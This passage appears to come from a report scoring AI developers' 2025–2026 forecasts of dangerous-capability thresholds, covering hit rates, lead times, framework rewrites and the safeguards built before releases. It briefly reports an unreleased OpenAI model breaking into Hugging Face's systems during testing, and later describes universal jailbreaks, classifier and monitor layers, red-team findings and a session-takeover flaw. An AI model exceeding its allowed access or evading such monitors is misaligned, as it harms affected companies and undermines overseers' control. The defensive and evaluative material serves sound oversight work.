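| A model will have the capability | True | Unsettled | Unsettled |
| A model will require stronger safeguards, under a rule that demands them unless the developer rules out the capability | True | True | Unsettled |
| The company will apply stronger safeguards | True | True | True |

A precautionary classification can fulfill a forecast about safeguards without showing whether a forecast about capabilities came true. In February 2025, Anthropic warned that its next model might require ASL-3 safeguards, and its classification of Opus 4 fulfilled that warning. In March, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic might build a model that year that would let unskilled people do the work of a trained virologist. That year has ended, but nobody can tell whether the forecast came true, because Anthropic neither demonstrated the capability in its leading 2025 models nor ruled it out.

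OpenAI usually forecast what its models would be able to do. In November 2025 it expected them "to cross the High cybersecurity threshold", and the precautionary classification of February 2026 did not show whether they had. The forecast came true in July, when OpenAI stated that two of its GPT-5.6 models had reached High.

A forecast that a model will need safeguards can be much more likely to come true than a forecast that it will have a dangerous capability. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the next model has the capability. The tests never rule out the capability in models that have it, but they rule it out in only a quarter of models that lack it. There is therefore a 20 per cent chance that they will rule it out in the next model. If the developer applies safeguards whenever the tests leave doubt, the forecast that the model will need safeguards has an 80 per cent chance of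 coming true, while the forecast that it will have the capability has a 20 per cent chance.

Suppose an outsider thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has the capability and an 80 per cent chance that the developer will apply the safeguards, which it would certainly do if the model had the capability. When the developer announces that it has applied them, the outsider should raise the estimated chance of the capability only from 20 to 25 per cent (20 divided by 80). If the developer had planned to apply the safeguards whatever the tests showed, the announcement should not change the estimate.

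Companies' later accounts can hide the uncertainty in a precautionary classification. In August 2026, OpenAI cited its biology preparations of June 2025 as an example of the "capability transitions" its framework had guided it through. A month earlier, it was still calling its biology classifications a precaution.

### Do these forecasts fulfil themselves?

A developer that expects to cross a threshold starts building safeguards. Once they are ready, applying them is easier than arguing over unclear test results, and the company has less reason to run slow experiments that might show the model is below the threshold. It applies the safeguards, and the resulting classification appears to confirm the forecast. Later models get the same classification because they are at least as capable. Anthropic did much of this when it stopped running uplift trials on its strongest models.

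OpenAI's 2025 framework requires extra safeguards during development for models "forecasted to reach Critical capability" as well as for models that have reached it. A forecast can therefore trigger the safeguards before OpenAI determines whether a model has reached that level.

ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI classified as High as a precaution, is a good example for this argument. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, a review by a website that tracks AI companies' safety practices, found that the agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests, though OpenAI had placed o3 below High. The review also noted that OpenAI was, for the first time, calling a system safe because of its safeguards and not just because it lacked dangerous capabilities. A company can make that change when its safeguards are ready, even if its models have barely improved.

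But a forecast of reaching a threshold doesn't always lead to a classification. OpenAI kept o3 below High after its first biology forecast and GPT-5.2-Codex below High after its first cybersecurity forecast. Google DeepMind's cybersecurity warning of May 2025 had not led to a classification sixteen months later.

The burden of added safeguards also gives a developer some reason not to classify every new model as dangerous. Anthropic expected its ASL-3 filters to block some legitimate requests and to add moderately to its computing costs. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) puts the computing power needed for the company's new monitoring at roughly 20 per cent of that used to run the monitored models.

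Defenders of precaution reply that the forecast was meant to help the company prepare its safeguards. Staff who build filters and security controls need to know when the company will have to use them, and Anthropic's February warning gave them that information. They didn't need to know whether Opus 4 could really help a novice make a weapon.

Waiting for proof would also defeat the policy, because the most convincing proof that a model can help a novice make a biological weapon would be an attack. Fortune (2025) quoted an OpenAI employee who could not say for sure that ChatGPT agent had this ability, but thought releasing it without comprehensive protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". *Risky Business*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised OpenAI for classifying the agent as High without definitive evidence.

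During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had not been running its monitoring on that model. Chief scientist Jakub Pachocki explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

The reply defends the policy well, but it applies only to forecasts about safeguards. It supports counting Anthropic's February warning, which was about safeguards, as correct. OpenAI had predicted that its models would cross the threshold. Its July 2025 classification shows that the company took this forecast seriously, but doesn't show that the models crossed the threshold.

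### Can the biological tests support a finding either way?

Independent reviewers found in 2025 that the biological tests were weak evidence of either danger or safety in a model. If the tests were better, the developer's choice of label would matter less.

In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed eight developers' biorisk tests. They found no strong evidence that language models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. But the tests made the risk plausible, so they judged Anthropic "largely justified" in applying ASL-3 to Opus 4.

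They reached this mixed conclusion partly because a high score on a written test is harder to interpret than a low one, and by June 2025 models had passed the expert baseline on most of the public tests. Automatically marked questions with fixed answers made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological tests, 50 per cent of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's.

The tests also differ in quality. Ho and Berg thought SecureBio's virology questions were the most informative, because they cover practical knowledge that is hard to find online. Expert virologists with internet access averaged only 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities. Ho and Berg were less impressed by tests with the same design as OpenAI's protocol troubleshooting test, because a real attacker could look up the correct version of the procedure.

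AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* focuses on how companies draw conclusions from test scores. OpenAI reported that o3 matched or beat human experts on several biology tests, but did not explain why it still rated the model below High or what result would have changed that rating. Google DeepMind cleared Gemini 2.5 Pro and published its scores on six multiple-choice tests, but did not compare them with human scores. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4, which does not show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

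If this criticism is right, a model may have crossed a threshold before its developer said so. o3 did better than 94 per cent of experts on virology questions in their own specialities, and AI Lab Watch argues that OpenAI never ruled out dangerous capability in that model. If o3 had the capability, OpenAI's February 2025 forecast came true in April, when the company announced that o3 had not reached the threshold.

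Poor elicitation can also make a model look safer than it is. When outside researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better methods, the score on one set rose from 5 to 100 per cent. When Google DeepMind recalculated a score on an AI research test to allow the model several attempts, it rose from about 0.15 to 0.72. Neither example comes from biology, but the same problem could affect any finding that a model is below a threshold.

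Outsiders can't easily check for such problems because developers leave so much out of their reports. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports on chemical and biological tests with a proposed reporting standard called STREAM, and recommended more transparency where reporting was still limited. Developers have good reason to withhold details that could help an attacker, but Ho and Berg found that they also left out harmless ones, such as the range of possible scores in Anthropic's uplift trial. Outsiders also rarely learn how one company's model does on another company's private tests, so they can't tell whether two companies would classify the same model the same way.

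Trials in a real laboratory would answer some of the objections, especially the one that written tests miss manual skill. But volunteers may do better than a real attacker could if they get an easy task and a fully equipped laboratory, or worse than a determined attacker with many months to work if the trial is short. A forecast about biological capability could therefore stay partly unsettled even after a good experiment.

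### When the threshold changes after the forecast

A developer can also affect the result by rewriting its policy while a forecast is still open. The table summarises the main changes at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Change | Earlier text | Later text | Effect on forecasts already made |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025: High in biology | Enables an expert to develop a new threat, or anyone with basic training to create a CBRN threat | Gives novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, to create known biological or chemical threats | Slightly easier to meet |
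| Anthropic, May 2025: ASL-3 security | Protects against theft by outsiders and Anthropic's own employees | Leaves out the most sophisticated insiders | ASL-3 easier to apply; capability threshold unchanged |
| Anthropic, 2026: AI research | Can fully automate an entry-level researcher's job | Can substitute for research scientists and engineers, or has doubled the pace of progress | Impossible to score without a finding under the old text |
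| Anthropic, 2026: upper biological threshold | Raises a team of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state programme | Significantly helps moderately resourced teams with expert support to make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes | Harder to score |
| OpenAI, announced August 2026 | The definitions of April 2025 | None in the announcement | No effect yet |

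OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025, 49 days after its February forecast about biology. The revision removed experts and new threats from the definition of High. This did not make the forecast harder to meet, because the forecast was about novices and known threats.

The new release rule probably mattered more, because it made a High rating less of an obstacle to selling a model. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could not release a model unless its safeguards brought its rating below High. From April 2025, OpenAI could release a model still rated High if its safeguards reduced the risk enough.

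OpenAI also dropped the Low and Medium ratings, removed persuasion from the framework and stopped setting thresholds for nuclear and radiological capabilities. After that, nobody could have scored a forecast that a model would reach High in one of those areas.

Another clause lets OpenAI relax its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer and judge that the overall risk will not rise meaningfully. A forecast that a model will need a certain level of protection in any area could therefore fail because of a rival's decision.

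On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security requirements, which left it with fewer kinds of theft to guard against. Under the earlier text, the company might have needed stricter controls on its staff or a later release date. The change made it easier for Anthropic to release a model under ASL-3, but it did not affect whether Opus 4 had reached the CBRN-3 threshold. Nor did it make the February forecast that a model might require ASL-3 any easier to meet.

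Anthropic was also inconsistent about the capability threshold. Its policy refers to significantly helping people create or obtain "and deploy" weapons, while a footnote in the report on activating ASL-3 refers to help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" them. Under a literal reading of the footnote, a model could meet the threshold by helping with only one of these steps. Anthropic uses both versions in the same report and probably did not intend a change, but someone scoring a forecast could get a different answer from each.

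Anthropic's rewritten 2026 policy sets a higher standard for AI research than the old threshold, AI R&D-4. A model can fall below the new standard and still meet the old one, so findings that later models are below the new standard cannot show whether Anthropic's February warning about AI R&D-4 was right. Anthropic could still settle this by publishing one more finding under the old definition.

The two biological definitions are closer, but the old one compares a team's performance with that of a state weapons programme, while the new one is partly about how destructive the resulting weapons would be. A model might help a team work at the level of a state programme without leading to a weapon far more destructive than past catastrophes. Amodei's ASL-4 forecast could therefore come true under the old definition and fail under the new one.

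On 18 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite its framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) says this was because models were approaching or reaching the Critical thresholds. It adds that most of the framework dates from 2023, although OpenAI had redrafted the thresholds in 2025. In its announcement, OpenAI called for a "broader approach" that would extend beyond the current framework, but published no new definitions. The posts from 7 October to 9 November listed on OpenAI's *Safety* page do not include a new version of the framework.

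In April 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework again before any of its models reached Critical. That forecast was wrong in substance, because when OpenAI found on 1 September 2026 that Astra was Critical, it used the same two conditions as in the April 2025 text.

The delay made the Astra finding easier to trust, because OpenAI had written those conditions 504 days earlier and could not have adjusted them to fit the result. The next Critical finding may be harder to interpret, because OpenAI has begun preparing for models that could reach Critical in biology and may rewrite the biology definition before one does.

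OpenAI now has a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which applies to models covered by the European Union's AI Act. The company notes that the Preparedness Framework "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk", so future forecasts will be clearer if OpenAI names the framework as well as the threshold.

The fairest way to score a forecast is to use the definition in force when the developer made it. Outsiders can do this only if the developer keeps reporting results against that definition. Google DeepMind did not do so for Gemini 3 Pro after changing its cybersecurity threshold in September 2025, and Anthropic has not done so for AI R&D-4.

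## How often did the forecasts come true, and with how much notice?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind made five forecasts between February 2025 and November 2026 that can now be scored. On a loose reading, where a forecast comes true if the developer applied the safeguards or declared the threshold reached, four of the five came true. On a strict reading, where a model must have shown the capability, one came true, one failed and three are unsettled. The median notice for the four that came true on the loose reading was 83 days. OpenAI also reached two thresholds that it had never publicly forecast.

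### The counting rules

Each threshold counts once per developer, however often the developer repeated the warning. OpenAI forecast High capability in biology three times in 2025 on much the same evidence, and counting these as three successes would give it extra credit for repeating itself. Notice is measured from the first warning in 2025 or later, since most earlier statements were too vague to time usefully.

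This section counts both hedged and firm forecasts. Google DeepMind wrote only that reaching a threshold was possible, and Anthropic used "may" in both of its forecasts. Counting only firm forecasts would leave just OpenAI's two.

The count excludes statements about models the developer had already tested, because those are assessments rather than forecasts. It also excludes forecasts that are still open, such as Dario Amodei's range of dates for ASL-4, and warnings that give no expected date, such as OpenAI's preparations for the Critical threshold in biology.

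Leaving out forecasts that are still open overstates the developers' accuracy, because a forecast without a deadline can only be resolved by coming true. Google DeepMind's forecast could fail because it had a rough deadline.

### The scorecard

| Developer | Forecast date | Wording | Threshold | Outcome | Outcome date | Lead time | Loose reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
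| Anthropic | 24 Feb 2025 | "Substantial probability" that the next model may require ASL-3 | ASL-3, because of biology | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 | 22 May 2025 | 87 days | True | Unsettled |
| OpenAI | 25 Feb 2025 | Expects its models to cross "in the near future" | High, biology | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High | 17 July 2025 | 142 days | True | Unsettled |
| Google DeepMind | 9 May 2025 | Crossing possible "in the next few months" | Cyber uplift level 1 | Every model tested in the period is below the threshold | November 2025 at the latest | None | False | False |
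| OpenAI | 18 Nov 2025 | Expects its models to cross "in the near future" | High, cybersecurity | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High, then finds that two GPT-5.6 models reach it | 5 Feb 2026, then 9 July 2026 | 79 days, then 233 | True | True |
| Anthropic | 2 Nov 2026 | "May imminently meet" the threshold | AI research, doubled pace of progress | Anthropic declares the threshold met because of expected progress | 10 Nov 2026 | 8 days | True | Unsettled |

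The loose hit rate is therefore 80 per cent. The strict hit rate is between 20 and 80 per cent, because three of the cases cannot be settled.

Some forecasts were about safeguards and others about capability, so neither reading fits all of them. Judged by what each one predicted, Anthropic's two forecasts and OpenAI's cybersecurity forecast came true, Google DeepMind's did not, and OpenAI's biology forecast is still unsettled.

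News outlets have sometimes made a precautionary rating sound like a test result. In December 2025, Axios recalled OpenAI's June warning about biology and wrote that ChatGPT agent "did indeed rate 'high'". Semafor's *OpenAI warns its latest model raises bioterror risk* (2025) had kept closer to the company's wording in July, reporting that OpenAI was "treating" the model as High.

Anthropic's forecast about AI research is the weakest of the four successes. Pearl (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Recursive Self-Improvement Alarm Has Been Triggered*, quotes the forecast, "may imminently meet", from the version of the company's share prospectus filed on 2 November. On 9 November, Zinner reports, Anthropic published a system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, which it judged to be below the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The next day it filed another version of the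 prospectus, declaring the threshold met. The forecast came true because Anthropic's policy counts a projected doubling as meeting the threshold.

It is also debatable whether Anthropic applied any safeguards as a result. In the 10 November filing, it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that on 30 November Amodei announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with the pace of development. If a hit requires safeguards as well as a declaration, and the pause does not count as a safeguard, the loose hit rate is three of five.

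### The assessments

In August 2025, Google DeepMind could not rule out that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had crossed a safety threshold, and in August 2026 OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had crossed one. Both statements were about existing models, so they were not forecasts. Deep Think was later found not to have crossed its threshold, while Astra was found to have crossed its own.

Counting both statements as forecasts would raise the loose hit rate to six of seven, because Google DeepMind had released Deep Think with extra safeguards while it investigated. On the strict reading, there would be two successes, two failures and the same three unsettled cases. Including assessments would therefore improve the developers' record only on the loose reading.

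### Did the very next model cross?

After three of the four forecasts that concerned models, the developer judged its next release to be below the threshold. OpenAI placed o3 below High in biology and GPT-5.2-Codex below High in cybersecurity, and Google DeepMind found that its next version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had not reached the critical capability level (CCL). The other forecast was followed by Claude Opus 4, which did get the stronger safeguards.

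The next model crossed the threshold in one of the four cases. Only Anthropic had made a forecast about its next model, so the other three cases are not failed forecasts. They do suggest that an expected crossing is more likely to come with the second release after a warning than with the first.

### How much notice the public got

The four successful forecasts had lead times of 8, 79, 87 and 142 days. The median was 83 days, or about twelve weeks. Without the eight-day case, the median would be 87 days.

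These figures depend on which statement the count starts from. Counting from Anthropic's two-year forecast of September 2023 would lengthen its notice from 87 days to 611 and raise the median to about 110. Counting from the last warning before each declaration would shorten OpenAI's notice from 142 days to 29 in biology and from 79 days to 13 in cybersecurity.

All of these lead times end on the day of the developer's announcement. A model may have acquired the capability before or after that day, as OpenAI's two dates for the High threshold in cybersecurity suggest.

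Anthropic's forecast for AI research may have come after the threshold was crossed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold with the models it had on 15 July 2026. METR had access to Anthropic's private data, and according to Zinner it calculated from the company's own figures that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.97, just short of doubling. If Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, its forecast of 2 November came at least 110 days late. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it by then.

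In the first version of its prospectus, dated 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had occurred. A week later it added that this had already happened. In such cases, the company cannot give the public advance notice.

### Crossings without a forecast

A developer can also fail by reaching a threshold that it never warned about. A scorecard built only from forecasts leaves out such failures, so a company could get a perfect score by forecasting only what it was sure of.

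OpenAI has done this twice, with Critical in cybersecurity on 1 September 2026 and with High in AI research on 17 November.

Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) reported on 25 July that some outside experts thought OpenAI might already have crossed its own internal red lines. That was 13 days before OpenAI first wrote that it could not rule out Critical. But part of the experts' complaint was that safeguards were missing for models already treated as High, so they were not simply forecasting what Astra would do.

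The three companies declared that they had reached seven thresholds, or acted as if they had. They had publicly forecast four of the seven. The count includes Google DeepMind's extra safeguards for Deep Think, though the company later concluded that the model had not reached the threshold. Only OpenAI has found that its models actually had the capabilities in question. It made three such findings (High in cybersecurity, Critical in cybersecurity and High in AI research) and had forecast only the first.

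Developers therefore gave more warning of precautions than of demonstrated capabilities. One likely reason is that taking a precaution is a decision, which a company can plan months ahead and announce when it likes. Demonstrating a capability depends on test results, and in Astra's case OpenAI seems to have had those only days before it told the public. Another likely reason is that thresholds for AI research received less attention than the first thresholds in biology, which people had studied for years.

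### How little five cases prove

The most favourable count excludes Google DeepMind's forecast, on the grounds that "possible" was not a prediction, and gives four successes out of four. Even that would be weak evidence that the developers forecast well, because with a true success rate of 50 per cent they would still get four out of four one time in sixteen.

Statisticians express this as a lower bound. If each forecast has the same chance *p* of coming true, and the forecasts are independent, the chance of four successes in a row is *p*⁴. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives

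*p* = 0.05^(1/4) ≈ 0.47.

A success rate below 47 per cent would produce four successes in four less than one time in twenty, so such rates are implausible, but any rate from 47 to 100 per cent is compatible with the record. Including Google DeepMind's miss makes the result four of five, and the same method then gives a lower bound of about 34 per cent. On the strict reading, with one success in two settled cases, the bound is below 3 per cent, so almost any success rate is compatible with the data.

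Pushing the bound above 90 per cent would take 29 successes in a row, or about ten years at the rate of five scoreable forecasts in 21 months.

The true uncertainty is larger, because the cases are not independent. OpenAI worded its two forecasts almost identically, and the same advisory group reviewed both outcomes. Anthropic and OpenAI issued their biology warnings one day apart, about models of the same generation, and relied on the same kinds of written test. If those two warnings are counted as one event, the favourable count falls to three out of three, and the lower bound to 37 per cent.

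The developers chose which thresholds to forecast and when, and presumably issued warnings when a crossing already looked likely. The hit rate is therefore some evidence of how reliable their published warnings are, but much weaker evidence of how well they can predict in general.

### Why "substantial probability" has no grade

Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 50 per cent always scores 0.25.

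Anthropic wrote in February 2025 of a "substantial probability" that its next model might require ASL-3. If the event happened, the forecast's Brier score, on which 0 is perfect, depends on what probability Anthropic meant. A 60 per cent forecast would score (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16, and a 90 per cent forecast would score 0.01. Some people would call even 30 per cent substantial when the subject is biological weapons. That forecast would score 0.49, worse than the 0.25 for a 50 per cent forecast.

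The order reverses if the event did not happen, as someone might argue by counting Claude Sonnet 4 as the "next model". A forecast of 90 per cent then scores 0.81, 60 per cent scores 0.36 and 30 per cent scores 0.09. When a company forecasts in words rather than numbers, readers can therefore wait for the result and pick the number that makes the forecast look best, even if the company didn't intend that.

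Probabilities can also change which forecast looks better. If Google DeepMind's "possible" meant 20 per cent, its forecast scores 0.04, because no model reached the threshold in the following months. That is better than Anthropic's 0.16 at 60 per cent, although Google DeepMind's forecast is the only failure on the scorecard. A true-or-false verdict penalises a developer for mentioning a risk that it thinks is real but unlikely, even though public warnings should cover such risks.

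A numerical forecast would have avoided these problems. Anthropic did publish numbers in 2024, when it gave Claude 3 Opus a 30 per cent chance of passing certain warning tests, but in that case the outcome was missing.

### What outsiders expected

Outside forecasters did make numerical predictions. Their record is useful for comparison because they had no access to unreleased models and no say in how a company classified its models.

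The largest sample comes from a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports answers from 421 people, collected between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, just before the developers' warnings of February 2025. Four questions were about whether OpenAI would raise its risk ratings by the end of 2025. The ratings came from the company's 2023 framework, in which a Medium rating was one level below High and did not prevent release.

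The median respondent gave a 60 per cent chance that OpenAI would report Medium risk in cybersecurity and 65 per cent for Medium in model autonomy. Both happened within weeks, with deep research and o3-mini. The median for High in CBRN was only 30 per cent, but Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* marks that question "Yes" too. The median for the fourth question, on persuasion, was 40 per cent, but the question could not be resolved because OpenAI dropped the category.

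The Brier scores for the three medians are 0.16, 0.12 and 0.49 (CBRN). Their average is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50 per cent each time, almost entirely because of the CBRN forecast.

Epoch AI's table records the CBRN question as a "Yes", but the outcome is less clear than that. According to *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far*, the survey's organisers expected in May 2025 to record it as ambiguous, because OpenAI's new framework tracked biology and chemistry differently. Epoch AI justifies the "Yes" by writing that GPT-5.2 "seems to have met this bar" of real help to non-experts, but OpenAI was still calling its biology classifications a precaution in July 2026. The respondents who said 30 per cent may have correctly judged what OpenAI's models could do while misjudging what the company would announce. Their average improves to 0.14 without the CBRN question.

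Epoch AI suggests that the estimate was low because respondents underrated how much a model could help people without expertise, and because some thought OpenAI would be reluctant to report a higher risk. The estimate was low even though half of the respondents thought machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030.

They also predicted ordinary test scores fairly well. Their median forecast for RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, was 1.1, and the best result was 1.13. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, their median was 40 per cent and the best result was 40.7. Their one large miss among the tests was on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks, where they expected 62 per cent and the best model got 82. Forecasting a threshold also requires predicting the company's decision, which the score alone does not determine.

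Smaller groups disagreed widely about the same CBRN question. *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), on the forecasting site Metaculus, stood at 40 per cent with nine forecasters and at 10 per cent at another time. Scored as a "Yes", those forecasts have squared errors of 0.36 and 0.81.

In mid-2025 Metaculus also opened questions about dates. Each estimate below was taken at a single point in time. Two of the questions had only one forecaster each, so the estimates show what a few interested people thought rather than the view of a crowd.

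Metaculus' *When will OpenAI first report that an AI system has achieved* (2025) showed a single forecaster's date of 20 April 2026 for High in cybersecurity. That was 74 days after OpenAI's precautionary classification and 80 days before its positive finding, either of which could count as the first report. The same person's date for Critical was 23 April 2027, about eight months too late. In biology, Metaculus showed 14 April 2026 for High, nearly nine months after OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as High.

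Forecasts about AI research drew more interest and were further off. With 45 forecasters, the Metaculus forecast for reaching High was 16 December 2028, and OpenAI announced High 25 months before that date. The same question had shown 7 April 2029 when it had 42 forecasters, so the forecast had been moving slowly in the right direction. On Manifold, where people bet mostly with play money, traders in *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level on AI* gave a 31 per cent chance that it would happen before 2027.

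Traders also misjudged the order in which the thresholds would be reached. In Manifold's *Which High-risk threshold as defined by OpenAI will be reached first*, they gave the highest probability, 23 per cent, to a model that could do novel AI research on a real codebase. They gave 17 per cent to a model that could help a student who had taken one introductory course create a known CBRN threat. Biology came first, at least as a precaution, and AI research came last of OpenAI's three areas.

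Outsiders did better on Anthropic's first threshold. Manifold's page for *Will Anthropic announce one of their AI systems is ASL-4 or higher* includes a list of related questions, one of which shows a 75 per cent chance of an ASL-3 announcement before the end of 2025. The list also shows a 59 per cent chance of Anthropic releasing a reasoning model before March, so it probably predates Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was such a model. Traders therefore seem to have thought ASL-3 likely that year before Anthropic's February warning, without having seen any of its unpublished results. Their 75 per cent forecast scores 0.06 if the precautionary classification counts as an ASL-3 announcement.

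The warning still gave them new information, because it pointed to the next model and not just to some model that year. But it added less than an 87-day lead time might suggest.

Outside forecasts of the next tier have not yet resolved. Some time after May 2025, traders in Manifold's *When will Anthropic reach or surpass ASL-4* gave Anthropic a 20 per cent chance of getting there before 2027 and a 50 per cent chance before 2028. The forecasting service FutureSearch is now more confident. In *Will Anthropic make a formal public ASL-4-equivalent capability-threshold determination*, it gives a 78 per cent chance of this by 21 May 2027, mainly because it expects Anthropic to document new safeguards in a risk report due around February.

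FutureSearch does not accept Anthropic's 10 November declaration as an answer to its question, because Anthropic did not name a model that had crossed the threshold. Under that rule, Anthropic's forecast from eight days earlier would count as open instead of successful, and the loose hit rate would be three of four.

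## Did advance notice change what developers did?

Anthropic and OpenAI used the months after their 2025 biology forecasts to finish and test safeguards, and both had most of those safeguards running when they released the models. OpenAI published no forecast that Astra would reach Critical in cybersecurity, and in August 2026 it had to stop part of its work while it built the protections. This suggests that advance notice helps, but a security incident shortly beforehand makes the Astra case harder to interpret.

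### What Anthropic built before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic had 87 days between its warning and the release of Opus 4 under ASL-3. In that time it had to make the model harder to misuse for biological weapons and its weights harder to steal.

On misuse, it concentrated on universal jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its refusals on many different forbidden requests. Experts had told Anthropic that most of the danger lay in long projects that need repeated help, so an attacker would need a jailbreak that kept working. A trick that extracted a single fact would be much less useful.

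The main defence was a set of classifiers, separate language models that check Claude's inputs and outputs in real time and block a narrow range of answers. To build them, Anthropic described which uses it prohibited, which were relevant to weapons but could be legitimate, and which were clearly harmless. It then generated artificial examples of each kind and trained the classifiers on them. Slower monitors analyse conversations afterwards, too late to block an answer but more thoroughly, and can show how often the classifiers fail. When someone reports a new jailbreak, Anthropic generates many similar attacks and retrains the classifiers on them, a process it expects to take days or weeks.

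Advance notice was probably most useful for testing. Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic attached the new classifiers to Claude 3.7 Sonnet and paid outside researchers to look for universal jailbreaks. This let it find faults in the safeguards using a model that did not need them. This programme and other tests uncovered a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic says it found fixes for them.

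To protect the weights, Anthropic added more than 100 security controls. Employees who need access must now use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and their access expires automatically. Another control limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model's weights took up one terabyte and the limit were one megabyte a second, copying them out would take almost 12 days, which would give the security team time to notice.

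The safeguards were in place on release day, but they were unfinished. The classifiers covered only biological weapons, the data limits were "preliminary", and Anthropic was still removing exceptions to its own controls. About 5.2 per cent of its employees worked on security or related tasks, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 per cent that its standard anticipated. Anthropic had narrowed the security requirement eight days before the release. Outside auditors had reviewed an early design of the controls and suggested improvements, but Anthropic made the final judgement that it met the standard.

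Some of this work began before the February warning, which mainly gave existing projects a deadline. Anthropic had already published its research on the classifiers and had discussed two-person access to weights in July 2023.

### What OpenAI built before ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT agent 142 days after its first biology forecast, and it too was building on more than a year of earlier work. OpenAI wrote in June 2025 that running early versions of the safeguards on models such as o3 had helped it improve the technical systems and fix problems in how staff reviewed flagged conversations.

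The agent had three automatic layers of protection. OpenAI trained the model to refuse requests about weapons and to avoid detailed instructions on biology that could serve both good and bad ends. A fast classifier then picked out conversations about biology, and a slower reasoning model judged whether each answer was safe to show. OpenAI published test results for all three:

| Layer | Test | Dangerous or relevant cases handled correctly | Share of flags that were right |
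|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own training | Hard prompts from testers with biosafety-related PhDs | 87.9% (o4-mini: 77.9%) | Not applicable |
| Topic classifier | Finding biology in a sample resembling real traffic | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Deliberately difficult examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

If the layers failed independently, about 2.4 per cent of hard requests would get past all of them. The real figure could be higher or lower, because OpenAI measured each layer on different examples and an attack that fools one layer may well fool the next. But an attacker would need to succeed many times over weeks or months, and OpenAI also banned accounts. When it sent two days of its testers' traffic through its enforcement process, reviewers identified and banned every active tester.

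Outside testers found weaknesses before the release. Sixteen experienced testers with biosafety-related PhDs made 179 submissions, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk limits. For each of those 16, OpenAI either fixed the cause or decided on review that its policy allowed the content. FAR.AI found three partial weaknesses, none of which defeated every layer of safeguards. It warned that the system relied heavily on monitoring the model's reasoning and tool use, which could become a single point of failure. It also thought the agent resisted biological jailbreaks better than comparable models it had tested.

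The British AI Security Institute found seven universal attacks that worked on early versions of the agent. OpenAI patched all seven, but it had not yet given the institute the updated system to retest when it published the system card. The work continued until the release of GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the institute thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. Its testers could still find universal attacks towards the end, but only with sophisticated techniques that set off many warnings. A real attacker would probably have lost their account before finding one. The testers were immune from bans and had other help that attackers lack, such as being able to see the monitor's reasoning.

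This is good evidence that advance notice changed the product. The institute began testing in May, after the February forecast and two months before the agent's release, and OpenAI met with the institute's staff about once a week to fix the problems they found. If OpenAI had not considered safeguards until the model was finished, it could not have completed four rounds of attack and repair without delaying the release.

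OpenAI's preparations for biological risks did not protect the agent from other dangers. In July, when the agent was already on sale, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws that could have let a skilled attacker take over the agent's session and impersonate its user on other websites. The attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the center's report.

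OpenAI had also not finished one planned safeguard, a programme to give vetted scientists a less restricted version of the model. NTI admired the release overall but asked how OpenAI would choose those scientists and how quickly it would catch a determined attacker. NTI thought the following months would be the real test.

OpenAI repeated the approach for High capability in cybersecurity. In December 2025, after its first forecast but before it classified GPT-5.3-Codex, it was training models to respond safely to harmful requests and setting up a Frontier Risk Council of outside security experts, Coulton reported. By September 2026, the council was also commenting on OpenAI's attack scenarios for Critical capability in biology.

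### What OpenAI stopped in August 2026

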